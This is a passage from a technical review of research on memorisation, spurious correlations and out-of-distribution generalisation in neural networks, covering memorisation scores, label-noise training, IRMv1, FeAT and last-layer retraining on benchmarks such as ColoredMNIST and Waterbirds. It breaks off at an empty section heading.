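mem(i) = P(correct on example i after training with it) − P(correct on example i after training without it)

The score mem(i) differs from the noise coefficient ρᵢ. In Kou and colleagues' benign regime, a correctly labelled example has a ρᵢ of order 1 but a mem(i) close to zero, because the network would have classified it correctly without training on it. Only examples with flipped labels have a mem(i) close to 1, because the network can't predict those labels without training on them.

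Measuring mem(i) directly for 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs. They trained each network on a random 70% of the training images, so for every image they could compare the networks trained with it to those trained without it.

About 32% of ImageNet's training images scored 0.3 or more for memorisation. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. Feldman and Zhang also looked for pairs in which one memorised training image raised accuracy on one test image by at least 15 points, and found 1,015 in CIFAR-100. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, lowered overall accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all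 of this loss came from the 888 test images in the pairs, on which accuracy fell from 72% to 45%.

Removing an image takes away everything a network could learn from it, not just the memorised part, so the first comparison is only indirect evidence about memorisation. The pairs are better evidence because the loss falls almost entirely on a few test images that mostly look like the removed ones. Some pairs look too much alike, since CIFAR-100 contains many near-duplicates, and these produce most of the largest effects. But more than 80% of the effects that Feldman and Zhang found were below 40 points, and those pairs are usually similar images from different sets of photographs.

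None of this could happen in the patch model. Its sample noise is fresh for every example, so a memorised noise vector never resembles anything in the test set.

### Noise that differs between classes

Xu and Chen (2025), in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, see a conflict here. The sharp threshold predicts harmful overfitting when example-specific noise is strong, as it is in long-tailed data, yet large networks rarely overfit harmfully in practice. They trace the conflict to the assumption that noise has the same distribution in every class, and replace the noise patch with

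ξ = A_y ζ

The entries of ζ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance 1, and A_y is a matrix that depends on the class y. The noise still averages to zero in every class, but each class now has its own directions of variation. Handwritten sevens, for instance, might vary mostly in slant and zeros mostly in width. The noise remains perpendicular to every class's signal vector.

Memorised noise can now help the network classify new examples. The filters for class k accumulate noise vectors from class k, which lie mostly along the directions in which that class varies. A new example from class k has noise along the same directions, so its inner products with the memorised vectors tend to be large in magnitude. These inner products are as often negative as positive, but the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. Larger magnitudes therefore increase the total response from the filters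 of the correct class.

How large is this effect? The typical inner product between a noise vector from class k and one from class j is ‖A_kᵀA_j‖, where the bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With n_k training examples in class k, Xu and Chen's theorem depends on two quantities:

- signal-to-noise: n_k²‖μ_k‖⁴ / (n_j‖A_kᵀA_j‖²)
- noise correlation ratio: Γ = n_k‖A_kᵀA_k‖² / (n_j‖A_kᵀA_j‖²)

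If the first quantity is large for every other class j, the error on class k is small. With equal class sizes and the same noise in every class, this condition matches the plain-ReLU threshold up to constants. The second quantity, Γ, compares how strongly noise vectors resemble others from their own class with how strongly they resemble those from another class. If Γ is large, the error on "long-tailed" examples of class k is at most a sum of terms of the form exp(−cL²Γ), where L measures how long-tailed they are. If both quantities are small, the error stays above a constant. The original model has equal class sizes and the same noise in every class, so Γ = 1 and memorisation does not help in this way.

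The definition of "long-tailed" weakens the second result. Xu and Chen call an example long-tailed if the trained filters of its own class respond to its noise at least L times as strongly as is typical. The theorem therefore guarantees good accuracy on examples whose noise already clearly indicates the right class. These need not be the rare examples Feldman and Zhang had in mind.

Xu and Chen also infer that more data from one class can hurt another, because n_j is in the denominator of Γ. They connect this with an earlier observation that discarding data from a majority group can reduce errors on a minority. But n_j appears in an upper limit on the error, which can rise without the actual error rising.

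Their simulations used five classes of 100 examples each, in 1,000 dimensions. Test accuracy rose with the length of the signal and with Γ, and at high Γ it was nearly perfect even when the signal had almost vanished. They raised Γ by strengthening the noise along a single direction and leaving the other directions unchanged. At high Γ, each class therefore has one direction of its own that stands out, and that direction is almost a second signal with a random sign.

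On real images, they scored each example by how much it adds to the measured variation within its class. Computing this score requires no training. Scrawled digits in MNIST and hard-to-recognise objects in CIFAR-10 scored high. Removing high-scoring images reduced accuracy much more than removing low-scoring ones. This agrees with the theory, but the experiment doesn't measure what the networks memorised.

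Xu and Chen's noise depends on the label, so it isn't sample noise in the sense of the original theorems, and their result doesn't contradict those theorems. Their result does limit how far the theorems apply to photographs, where much of the detail that looks accidental is shared with other images in the class.

### Suppressing memorisation during training

*How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* tests the original kind of noise by changing the training method. The modified method flips each training label with a small probability p at every step, independently of earlier steps. An example with the wrong label in one step usually has the right one in the next, so there is no fixed set of wrong labels for the network to memorise.

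The network has two layers and uses squared ReLU, and the recorded labels are all correct. The theorems cover a low-SNR regime in which n·SNR² is below about 1, ignoring logarithmic factors, and d is larger than n². In this regime, standard gradient descent reduces the training loss to any target but leaves a test error of at least 0.24. With random label flips, the training loss never gets close to zero, but the test error is at most 2·exp(−Cd/n²) for some constant C.

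In both methods, early training depends on whether the signal or noise responses grow faster, as in networks with higher powers of ReLU. With squared ReLU, each response grows at a rate proportional to its size, and the noise responses grow faster when n·SNR² is below 1. The network therefore uses the noise in its training examples to fit them while γ is still close to zero.

In standard training, γ stays there, because gᵢ has shrunk for every fitted example.

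Random flips change what happens next. Let M = yᵢf(xᵢ) be the margin by which the network gets example i right. A step with the correct label raises the noise response in proportion to 1/(1 + exp(M)), which is small when M is large. A step with the flipped label lowers it in proportion to 1/(1 + exp(−M)), which is then close to 1. The average push is proportional to

(1 − p)/(1 + exp(M)) − p/(1 + exp(−M))

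and it is zero when M = log((1 − p)/p). For p = 0.1, that margin is about 2.2. One flipped step there undoes the work of nine correct ones, and at any larger margin the flips win. Since the margin comes almost entirely from the example's own noise at this stage, the flips put a cap on ρᵢ.

The signal keeps growing because the noise responses stay slightly below the balance point, where the average push on γ is still positive. At an exact balance, γ would stop growing too, because the same factors multiply the push on it. The noise responses stay below that point because each changes by a percentage of itself, rising slightly on most steps and falling sharply on a flipped one. Percentage changes that average zero still lower a quantity. For example, a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves it 1% lower. γ receives the average push from all the examples at once, so the flips largely cancel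 out. The formal proof shows that the noise coefficients stay within a constant range while γ grows exponentially until it is large enough to classify new examples.

The flipped version takes longer to generalise than standard training takes to fit its training set, by a factor of about n·SNR².

One simulation used n = 200, d = 2000, σ = 0.5, a signal of length 2 and p = 0.1. Standard training reduced the training loss almost to zero, but the noise coefficients were far larger than the signal coefficients and test accuracy was poor. With label flipping, the training loss hovered around 0.5 and test accuracy rose steadily. These settings are at the edge of what the theory covers, since n·SNR² is 1.6 and d is well below n² = 40,000. In further runs with n between 100 and 700, label flipping gave perfect test accuracy over a wider range of SNRs than standard training did.

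Label flipping also helped VGG-16, a standard image classifier, when it was trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with artificial noise added to their fine detail. Test accuracy was higher with label flipping at every noise level, and the advantage grew with the noise. But as in the vision transformer experiments, the added noise is the kind the theory assumes.

This is the most direct evidence that memorising sample noise can cause failure, because the data stay the same and only the training method changes. The successful network still has sizeable noise coefficients, so memorising some noise does not by itself cause failure. Standard training fails because the network fits its examples through their noise so early that no gradient is left to learn the signal.

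### Suppressing memorisation in larger networks

In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) tried a more general form of suppression on ordinary images. They gave every training image a second label, chosen at random and fixed, and attached a small extra output layer to predict this label from the network's internal representation. The layer can do this only if the representation still identifies individual images. For a vision transformer trained normally on ImageNet, it predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly by the end of training.

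To suppress memorisation, they penalised the rest of the network whenever the extra layer succeeded. On ImageNet this raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, which has far fewer images, even a light penalty lowered test accuracy while training accuracy stayed the same. The benefit also disappeared on small subsets of ImageNet, although networks memorise more when they have less data. Suppression helped substantially when the training set contained deliberately wrong labels. But it left networks unable to recognise the rarest classes in a version of ImageNet where some classes have very few images.

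Becker and colleagues suggest that whether memorisation helps or hurts depends on how well the training set covers the data. If there are many examples of each kind, a network that can't memorise has to learn the features they share. But a small number of examples may share only accidents of sampling, and then a memorised image can be more useful than those shared features for classifying a new one. This explanation would reconcile Feldman and Zhang's results with those for label flipping, where every example contains the same signal and memorised noise never recurs.

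The ImageNet gain is harder to interpret. The penalty acted only on the final layer, and memorisation fell there but rose in layers 2 to 6. When Becker and colleagues applied the penalty to all twelve layers, memorisation fell in every layer but test accuracy didn't improve. They suspect that this was too harsh, since early layers may need details of individual images. Even if they are right, the gain came with more memorisation in some layers, so less memorisation may not be the reason for it.

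### Separating a learned rule from memorised labels

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, examined the parts of a trained network rather than changing how it was trained. This is easier when the correct rule is known exactly, so they used addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours. They used half of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training and gave a chosen share of those pairs random wrong answers. The noise here is wrong labels, not sample noise.

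The networks have two layers, and each neuron has one weight for every possible first number a, one for every second number b and one for every answer c. For networks that square their inputs instead of applying ReLU, theorists already know an exact solution in which all three sets of weights are waves:

cos(2πωa/113 + φ₁), cos(2πωb/113 + φ₂), cos(2πωc/113 + φ₃), with φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃

Squaring the sum of the first two waves produces, among other terms, a wave that depends only on a + b. Multiplying this by the third wave gives a score that is highest when c = a + b. Because every wave repeats after 113 steps, sums above 112 wrap around correctly. The outputs of neurons with different frequencies ω add up to a clear peak at the right answer.

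Liu and Lu found that ReLU networks learn something close to this. They therefore split each neuron's weights by frequency. They built one network from the strongest wave in each neuron's answer weights and the matching waves in its other weights, and another from everything left over.

With 80% of the labels wrong, the original network's output was heavily corrupted, but the network of dominant waves was still almost perfect on test pairs. The remainder fitted much of the wrong labelling and contributed little to test accuracy. The rule is still by far the most consistent pattern in the data because the errors are spread evenly over 112 wrong answers, so the correct answer appears 20% of the time and any particular wrong one about 0.7% of the time.

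They also tried a simpler filter on a transformer, keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer. Accuracy on the wrong training labels fell from 100% to 36.8%, and test accuracy rose from 76.8% to 87.8%.

The split does not cleanly divide the network's behaviour. Because of the ReLU, the outputs of the two parts don't add up to the output of the whole. Filtering also improved the accuracy of networks trained without any wrong labels, so the discarded part contains more than memorised errors. The method also requires knowing the form of the rule in advance. When Liu and Lu selected whole neurons without that knowledge, accuracy improved much less, which suggests that the same neurons encode both the rule and the exceptions.

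Memorisation does a different kind of damage here than in the label-flipping theorem. Liu and Lu's networks learned the rule before memorisation masked it, so filtering could recover it. In the squared-ReLU network trained by standard gradient descent, the signal coefficient γ never grew, so deleting the noise coefficients would leave little more than random starting weights. Kou and colleagues' plain-ReLU networks are closer to the arithmetic case. Their signal coefficient grows even on the harmful side of the threshold, so if the starting weights are small enough, the signal would determine the output once the memorised noise was deleted.

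### Where in the network memorisation happens

An earlier experiment found a separation by layer instead of by frequency. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label, so the labels carried no information. They trained a network made of a large encoder followed by a small "projector" that produced the labels. They used data augmentation, which shows the network a randomly altered copy of each image (cropped, flipped, recoloured or blended with another) at every step. The network eventually fitted all the random labels.

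To see what the encoder had learned, they classified each test image by the true labels of the 20 training images with the most similar encoder outputs. This gave the following accuracies for a ResNet-18 encoder:

| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 40.6% |
| Random labels, no augmentation | 12.4% |
| Random labels, with augmentation | 76.2% |
| True labels, with augmentation | 91.3% |

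Fitting random labels ruined the representation when training used no augmentation. With augmentation, the encoder learned useful features and contained almost no information about the random labels. Those labels could be decoded only from the projector, where accuracy on the true labels collapsed.

Anagnostidis and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited capacity. Augmentation produces far more distinct images than the network can memorise one by one, so the network has to treat altered copies of an image alike, which requires features that survive the alterations. In one check, they took 1,000 images and replaced the altered copies with different images of the same true class. The network could no longer use the resemblance between copies, and accuracy fell from 54.7% to 12.4%.

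Other experiments don't support a general rule that memorisation happens in the last layers. Feldman and Zhang took the representation from a fully trained network and retrained only its last layer on thousands of subsets of CIFAR-100. This left 38 training images with memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. Most of the memorisation had evidently already happened in the earlier layers, which placed atypical images close to others of their class. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini and colleagues (2023) combined three methods, including resetting individual layers to their state earlier in training, and found that the layers responsible for memorisation are generally not the final ones. They also found that memorisation often depends on about five neurons or channels scattered through the network.

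These studies use different tasks. When every label is random and every image comes in many versions, the useful features are unrelated to the labels, and the network can memorise the labels in its last layers. When most labels are correct, the same network has to fit both a memorised exception and the rule that applies to its neighbours. Liu and Lu's two-layer networks have no spare layers for exceptions. A method that removes memorisation by cutting or retraining the last layers may therefore work in one setting and fail in another.

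### Memorisation and out-of-distribution data

All of these experiments draw their test inputs from the same source as the training inputs, even where the test labels are cleaner, so none of the three tests by itself shows how memorisation affects accuracy out of distribution. In distribution, the removal experiments support the view that memorising rare but recurring detail helps. The label-flipping experiments show that memorising sample noise can prevent a network from learning the signal, and the arithmetic networks show that memorised labels can hide a rule that a network has learned.

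Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) changed the test distribution in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*. In their linear model, each input combines a few features, some common and some so rare that they occur only once in the training set. The test inputs combine several rare features that almost certainly never appeared together in training. If the training targets contain random errors with standard deviation σ, the model's average squared error on inputs with t rare features is at most about σ²t. A model that has learned each rare feature from a single example can therefore handle new combinations of them.

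They found a similar pattern in small neural networks that add up three handwritten digits. Some training inputs also contained characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, and each kind of character appeared only once. Networks that memorised the training data could handle new inputs containing two such characters. Networks did significantly worse if strong regularisation had kept them from memorising, or if they processed all three images together instead of one at a time.

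Memorisation helps out of distribution here, but the shift is mild. The combinations are new, but each digit or character adds the same amount to the sum as it did in training. Zhou and colleagues don't test shifts that change a feature's relation to the label, which are the shifts that make spurious features dangerous.

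## Ordinary training learns both the invariant and the spurious feature

A network that fails because it relies on a spurious feature may never have learned the invariant feature, or it may have learned both but given too much weight to the spurious one. Correcting the weighting takes little compute, since retraining the last layer may be enough, but learning a missing feature requires changing the earlier layers. Chen and colleagues proved that ordinary training learns both features at once in the two-patch model. The spurious feature grows faster if it predicts the training labels better than the invariant feature does.

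### Two signal coefficients

Written out in full, Chen and colleagues' signal patch is

x₁ = y · (r·v₁ + s·v₂)

where v₁ is the invariant feature and v₂ the spurious one, two perpendicular vectors of length 1. The random sign r is −1 with probability α in every environment, and s is −1 with probability β, which differs between environments. Each filter has two signal coefficients:

w(t) = w(0) + jγ_inv(t)·v₁ + jγ_spu(t)·v₂ + Σᵢ ρᵢ(t)·ξᵢ/‖ξᵢ‖²

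With a linear activation, example i changes γ_inv in proportion to gᵢrᵢ and γ_spu in proportion to gᵢsᵢ. At the start of training gᵢ is about ½ for every example, so γ_inv and γ_spu grow in proportion to the averages of r and s. If α = 0.25, the average of r is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If β = 0.1 in one training environment and 0.2 in the other, the average of s is 0.8 in the first and 0.6 in the second, or 0.7 overall. The spurious feature therefore starts out growing 1.4 times as fast as the invariant one.

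This growth stops when the gradients from different examples cancel. Let c_inv and c_spu be the amounts that the two features contribute to the network's output. Both features are right in 63.75% of the examples and both are wrong in 3.75%, a ratio of 17 to 1, so the gradients from these examples cancel when c_inv + c_spu reaches log 17 ≈ 2.83. The spurious feature alone is right in 21.25% of the examples, and the invariant feature alone in 11.25%, so the gradients from these examples cancel when c_spu − c_inv reaches log(21.25/11.25) ≈ 0.64. Solving for both gives c_inv ≈ 1.10 and c_spu ≈ 1.73, which are the log-odds that each feature is right, log(0.75/0.25) and log(0.85/0.15).

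So the network has learned the invariant feature, and gives it as much weight as its reliability warrants. But the spurious feature contributes more, so it determines the prediction whenever the two disagree. In Chen and colleagues' simulated test data, the invariant feature is always right, while the spurious feature is wrong for 90% of the examples in one half and 80% in the other. A network with these coefficients would be right on only 15% of the test examples.

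The theorem covers any α and β below ½, as long as α is larger than the average β. With enough examples, weak noise and a suitable learning rate, both coefficients converge, and γ_spu increases by more than γ_inv at every step.

Chen and colleagues' main simplification is the linear activation, which makes the two-layer network equivalent to a linear model. The noise is also so weak that it hardly affects the output during training, so the network can't fit its examples by memorising them. For non-linear activations, the appendix only outlines an argument, based on a 2020 result by Hu and colleagues that a wide two-layer network trained with squared loss behaves almost like a linear model early in training. The spurious feature should then grow faster at first here too, but they leave part of the derivation undone, and the argument doesn't cover later training.

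Both features also have the same length, which isolates the effect of correlation. A spurious feature that is stronger or simpler than the invariant one can have a much larger initial advantage. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), networks tend to ignore the invariant feature early in training if the spurious one is common and stronger.

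### The IRMv1 penalty

Many methods for OOD generalisation add a penalty to the ordinary loss to steer training towards invariant features. One of the best known is IRMv1, a practical version of invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019. IRM trains a model to use features for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. Invariant features meet this condition because they are equally reliable in every environment, whereas the best weight for a spurious feature changes from one environment to the next.

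Enforcing the condition exactly is a hard optimisation problem, since it contains a separate minimisation for each environment. IRMv1 replaces it with a cheaper check. Multiply the network's output by a number c, and see whether moving c away from 1 would lower the loss in any single environment:

loss = Σₑ Lₑ(f) + λ · Σₑ ( dLₑ(c·f)/dc at c = 1 )²

Here Lₑ is the average loss in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

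The fully trained network from the example above gives the spurious feature a weight that suits a reliability of 85%. This weight is too small for the environment where the feature is right 90% of the time and too large for the one where it is right 80% of the time. Larger outputs would lower the loss in the first environment and raise it in the second, with derivatives of about −0.058 and +0.058. Squaring the derivatives stops them from cancelling. A network that used only the invariant feature, with c_inv = 1.10, would have a derivative of zero in both environments.

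A network whose output is always zero also has zero IRMv1 penalty, because multiplying zero by c changes nothing. Chen and colleagues prove that a strong IRMv1 penalty, applied from the start of training, keeps both signal coefficients close to zero. The network starts near zero output, and to reach the network that uses only the invariant feature, it would have to pass through networks with a larger penalty. The theorem covers smooth non-linear activations but not ReLU, which has a kink.

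IRMv1 works better after ordinary training. Once both coefficients have converged, a step of IRMv1 raises γ_inv and lowers γ_spu. The environments differ only in how reliable the spurious feature is, so relying less on it reduces the mismatch between them. But if pre-training has left γ_inv near zero while γ_spu is large, a step of IRMv1 lowers γ_inv further. Chen and colleagues conclude that IRMv1 can strengthen an invariant feature the network has already learned but rarely finds a new one.

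Both results about pre-training are proved only for a single step in the linear model, with α = 0.25 and β = 0.1 and 0.2. Ordinary training would not produce the bad starting point in that model, because γ_inv stays more than half as large as γ_spu throughout. Chen and colleagues suggest that a harder feature, a much weaker correlation or the network's architecture could produce such a starting point in practice.

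The direction of the step also depends on how far the network has learned the spurious feature. In the model, when γ_inv is zero, a strong penalty lowers γ_inv if the spurious feature contributes 1.0 to the output, but raises it if the contribution is 1.73, its fully trained value. So even in the model, a strong penalty can improve a poorly learned invariant feature.

### ColoredMNIST

The usual test of these methods is ColoredMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in one of two colours. The task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). Shape is the invariant feature and colour is the spurious one. Because some labels are randomly flipped, shape does not predict the label perfectly either.

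Chen and colleagues used two versions. In the "025" version, shape disagrees with the label in 25% of the images, and colour disagrees in 10% of one training environment and 20% of the other, as in the worked example. In the "01" version, shape disagrees in only 10%, and colour in 20% and 25%, so shape is the better predictor even in training. These are the accuracies on the test data:

| Training method | 025 version | 01 version |
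|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.1% | 73.1% |
| Ordinary pre-training, then IRMv1 on the whole network | 67.3% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary pre-training, then IRMv1 with the learned features frozen | 59.8% | 73.8% |
| FeAT pre-training, then IRMv1 with the learned features frozen | 70.6% | 82.3% |
| Oracle, a reference score for a network free of the shortcut | 72.0% | 86.6% |

An accuracy of 17% on a two-class task is much worse than guessing, so colour must point to the wrong class in most test images. With the same frozen features, accuracy was 12.4% with an ordinary last layer and 59.8% with an IRMv1 last layer. The network must therefore have learned a good deal about shape, even though it based its predictions on colour.

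In the 025 version, Chen and colleagues had to stop ordinary pre-training after 150 epochs (passes through the training set) because longer training made the results much worse. This fits the theory less well, since in the theory longer pre-training helps because the invariant feature keeps growing. Memorisation may be the reason, as a real network can store the quarter of labels that contradict the shape. Their theorem rules out memorisation by assuming weak noise.

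### Training for richer features

Feature Augmented Training (FeAT) is Chen and colleagues' remedy for features that ordinary training learns poorly. It works in rounds:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way.
2. Split the training set into examples that the network classifies correctly (the retention set) and examples that it gets wrong (the augmentation set).
3. Attach a fresh last layer and continue training. The loss is the largest of the losses on the augmentation sets, plus a penalty if the earlier last layers start to do worse on their retention sets.
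4. Repeat until the network finds nothing new, then average the last layers from all the rounds.

If the network learned colour in the first round, its errors are mostly images whose colour is misleading, so the next round favours some other feature. The retention penalty is meant to keep the network from forgetting colour while it learns that feature. The full method also counts the whole training set as one of the augmentation sets, but the experiments use a lighter version that keeps only the latest split and the latest last layer.

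On the 025 version of ColoredMNIST, test accuracy was 11%, 71% and 10% after the first, second and third rounds, and training accuracy was 85%, 72% and 85%. Colour alone gives the correct label for 85% of the training images and shape alone for 75%, so the network seems to have switched from colour to shape and back. On the 01 version, test accuracy was 74%, 17%, 85% and 12% after successive rounds.

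The result therefore depends heavily on stopping at the right moment. Chen and colleagues add training-set accuracy to retention-set accuracy and discard a round if the total is below 130%. The total was 128.8% in the bad third round of the 025 version and 134.1% in the good third round of the 01 version. Raising the threshold by five points would have left the 01 version with a test accuracy of 17%, and lowering it by two points would have left the 025 version with 10%.

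FeAT also doesn't remove the need for a method like IRMv1. When Chen and colleagues put an ordinary last layer on frozen FeAT features in the 025 version, accuracy was 17.3%, about the same as for ordinary training.

The gains are smaller on WILDS, a collection of real datasets whose test data come from different hospitals, places, users or periods, or single out particular groups. The table shows the best score that any of five training objectives, including ordinary training and IRMv1, achieved after each kind of pre-training:

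| Dataset | Task | Measure | Ordinary pre-training | FeAT pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Tumours in tissue slides | Average accuracy | 76.1 | 80.4 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Accuracy on the worst group | 69.5 | 71.3 |
| FMoW | Land use in satellite images | Accuracy in the worst region | 33.6 | 34.0 |
| iWildCam | Animals in camera-trap photos | Macro F1 | 28.8 | 29.7 |
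| Amazon | Star ratings of reviews | 10th-percentile accuracy across users | 52.4 | 52.9 |
| RxRx1 | Genetic treatments of cells | Average accuracy | 30.2 | 30.7 |

Four of the six gains are below one point. The largest is on Camelyon17, where repeated runs of the same method differ by several points.

### Retraining only the last layer

If ordinary training learns the invariant feature, a new last layer should be able to use it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this on photographs in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, before Chen and colleagues proved their theorem. The first dataset, Waterbirds, contains pictures of waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds of water or land. The two combinations in which bird and background match have 3,498 and 1,057 training images, and the other two have 184 and 56. The standard measure is worst-group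 accuracy, the network's lowest accuracy across the four combinations.

After ordinary training, a ResNet-50 image classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. Another network, trained without any mismatched images, scored 38.4% on the original test images and 94% on the grey ones.

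Their repair, deep feature reweighting (DFR), freezes the whole network except the last layer. It then fits a new last layer by logistic regression, using a small set of held-out examples in which every combination is equally common. They compared it with group DRO, which trains the entire network to reduce the loss on the worst group and needs to know the group of every training example. Worst-group accuracy improved on all four of their benchmarks:

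| Dataset | Task | Spurious feature | Ordinary training | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | Hair colour | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Mentions of demographic groups | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

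Giving up a feature that predicts most labels lowered average accuracy by four or five points on every dataset except MultiNLI, where the drop was less than one point.

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov et al., 2022) later used DFR to measure how good a network's features are under different training methods. It found that features from ordinary training were about as good as those from specialised methods such as group DRO. The architecture and the kind of pre-training had a large effect on feature quality, and good choices led to worst-group accuracies of 97% on Waterbirds, 92% on CelebA and 50% on FMoW. The learning rate may matter too. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto et al., 2025) reports that networks make more use of invariant features when the learning rate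 is large.

Chen and colleagues applied the same measure to FeAT. On CivilComments, DFR scored 77.3% with both ordinary and FeAT features. On Camelyon17, where the retraining data included part of the test set, it scored 95.1% with ordinary features and 95.3% with FeAT features. FeAT helped most on these two datasets, but its advantage there probably doesn't come from extra invariant features, since a last layer trained on suitable data could get about as much from the ordinary ones. FMoW fits Chen and colleagues' explanation better, with 42.0% for ordinary features and 43.5% for FeAT features.

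### When the last layer is not enough

Pretraining weakens much of this evidence. The ResNet-50 networks were first trained on ImageNet, and the text networks on books and Wikipedia. Good bird features found after training on Waterbirds may be left over from ImageNet, in which case ordinary training only had to preserve them.

Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments without pre-training are better evidence on this point. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 at the top as the spurious feature and a harder picture at the bottom as the invariant one. When the top picture matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer could classify the bottom picture almost as well as a network trained on that picture alone. When the match was perfect, the original networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A new last layer could still classify the bottom picture if it showed a digit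 or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or a truck. A network can therefore learn the invariant feature poorly when the spurious one is perfectly predictive and much simpler.

Retraining the last layer also only partly corrects image classifiers' tendency to recognise objects by texture rather than shape. On test images where texture and shape conflict, a standard ResNet-50 followed shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining its last layer on images with the original texture removed. Training the whole network on such images gives 81.4%, so most of the possible improvement required training the earlier layers too.

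Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested DFR on medical data. DFR could improve accuracy on the worst group, but the retrained networks were still susceptible to spurious correlations.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte et al., 2025) found that retraining gave a clear improvement only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. Some earlier studies had found an improvement even when the two sets were equally unbalanced, which suggested that retraining itself corrects the bias. The paper varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately in each set. It also found that methods that appear to work without group labels balance the groups indirectly, for example by giving extra weight to examples that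 the original network gets wrong.

This limits DFR as a repair, because someone has to supply balanced data or a good substitute for it. But Hill and colleagues also found that retraining the last layer on data with a given balance worked about as well as training the whole network on data with that balance. Unbalanced training must then have produced features nearly as useful as those from balanced training, as Chen and colleagues' account predicts. However, these networks were also pre-trained, so the experiment can't show where the features came from.

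A last layer may also miss information that the earlier layers contain. An image classifier usually averages its features over all positions before passing them to the last layer, which mixes the object with its background. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) replaces this average with a small attention module that learns which positions to weight, and trains it on the frozen features. This worked better than both DFR and a version of DFR that retrained the final convolutional layer. That version had far more adjustable weights, so extra capacity alone doesn't explain the advantage. The gain remained when the frozen features came from a training method designed to learn better features.

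## A simple shortcut suppresses a harder signal

In Chen and colleagues' model, the network relies on the spurious feature because that feature predicts the training labels better than the invariant one does. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) pointed out that this can't be the whole explanation, because networks rely on backgrounds and other shortcuts even when the object's shape determines the label perfectly.

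Nagarajan and colleagues traced the problem to two kinds of imbalance in the training data. Another cause is that shortcuts are often easier to learn. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, June 2026) proved that a two-layer ReLU network can learn an easy shortcut so quickly that it fails to learn a harder signal, even though the signal would give perfect accuracy.

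### Shortcuts in an easy task

Nagarajan and colleagues begin with a task that is about as easy as possible, in which each input is just two numbers. The invariant number always equals the label y. The spurious number equals y with probability 1 − λ and −y with probability λ, so a small λ means a strong shortcut. The data contain only four distinct points, the corners of a square. The maximum-margin classifier, which is the linear classifier that stays as far as possible from the nearest training points, ignores the spurious number for any λ above zero. Gradient descent converges to this classifier, but very slowly.

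To see why, suppose the invariant number contributes c to the margin and the spurious number contributes s or −s. With the exponential loss, a close relative of the logistic loss, the average loss is

e^(−c) · ( (1 − λ)·e^(−s) + λ·e^s )

The best value of s is ½·log((1 − λ)/λ) for every c, which is 1.1 when λ = 0.1, while c grows only like the logarithm of the training time t. The shortcut's contribution relative to the signal's therefore shrinks like 1/log t, and it starts higher when the shortcut is stronger. Nagarajan and colleagues prove bounds of this form for a class of easy tasks and call the cause a **statistical skew**.

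In the four-point task, the classifier still gets misleading examples right when c exceeds s, so the skew matters mainly when the shortcut is stronger or the signal weaker at test time. To test for this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues took a balanced set of images and duplicated those with a helpful shortcut until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates don't change the maximum-margin classifier, but networks trained on the duplicated set were more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut's strength and direction at test time, both on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 images with a coloured line added.

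The other imbalance, a **geometric skew**, affects the maximum-margin classifier itself. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this classifier needs larger weights to fit a larger training set, perhaps because a larger set contains more unusual examples. If the shortcut fits the majority of examples, the weights on the invariant features only have to fit the minority, so they can be much smaller. The maximum-margin classifier fits the data with the smallest possible weights, so it uses the shortcut.

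Let r be the length of the invariant weights needed for the minority alone, divided by the length needed for the whole set. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the shortcut's weight lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. For r = 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the shortcut then lowers an example's margin by at least 1.6, which is enough to misclassify any example whose margin was 1. As r approaches 1, the upper bound falls to zero and the classifier stops using the shortcut.

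### Extreme simplicity bias

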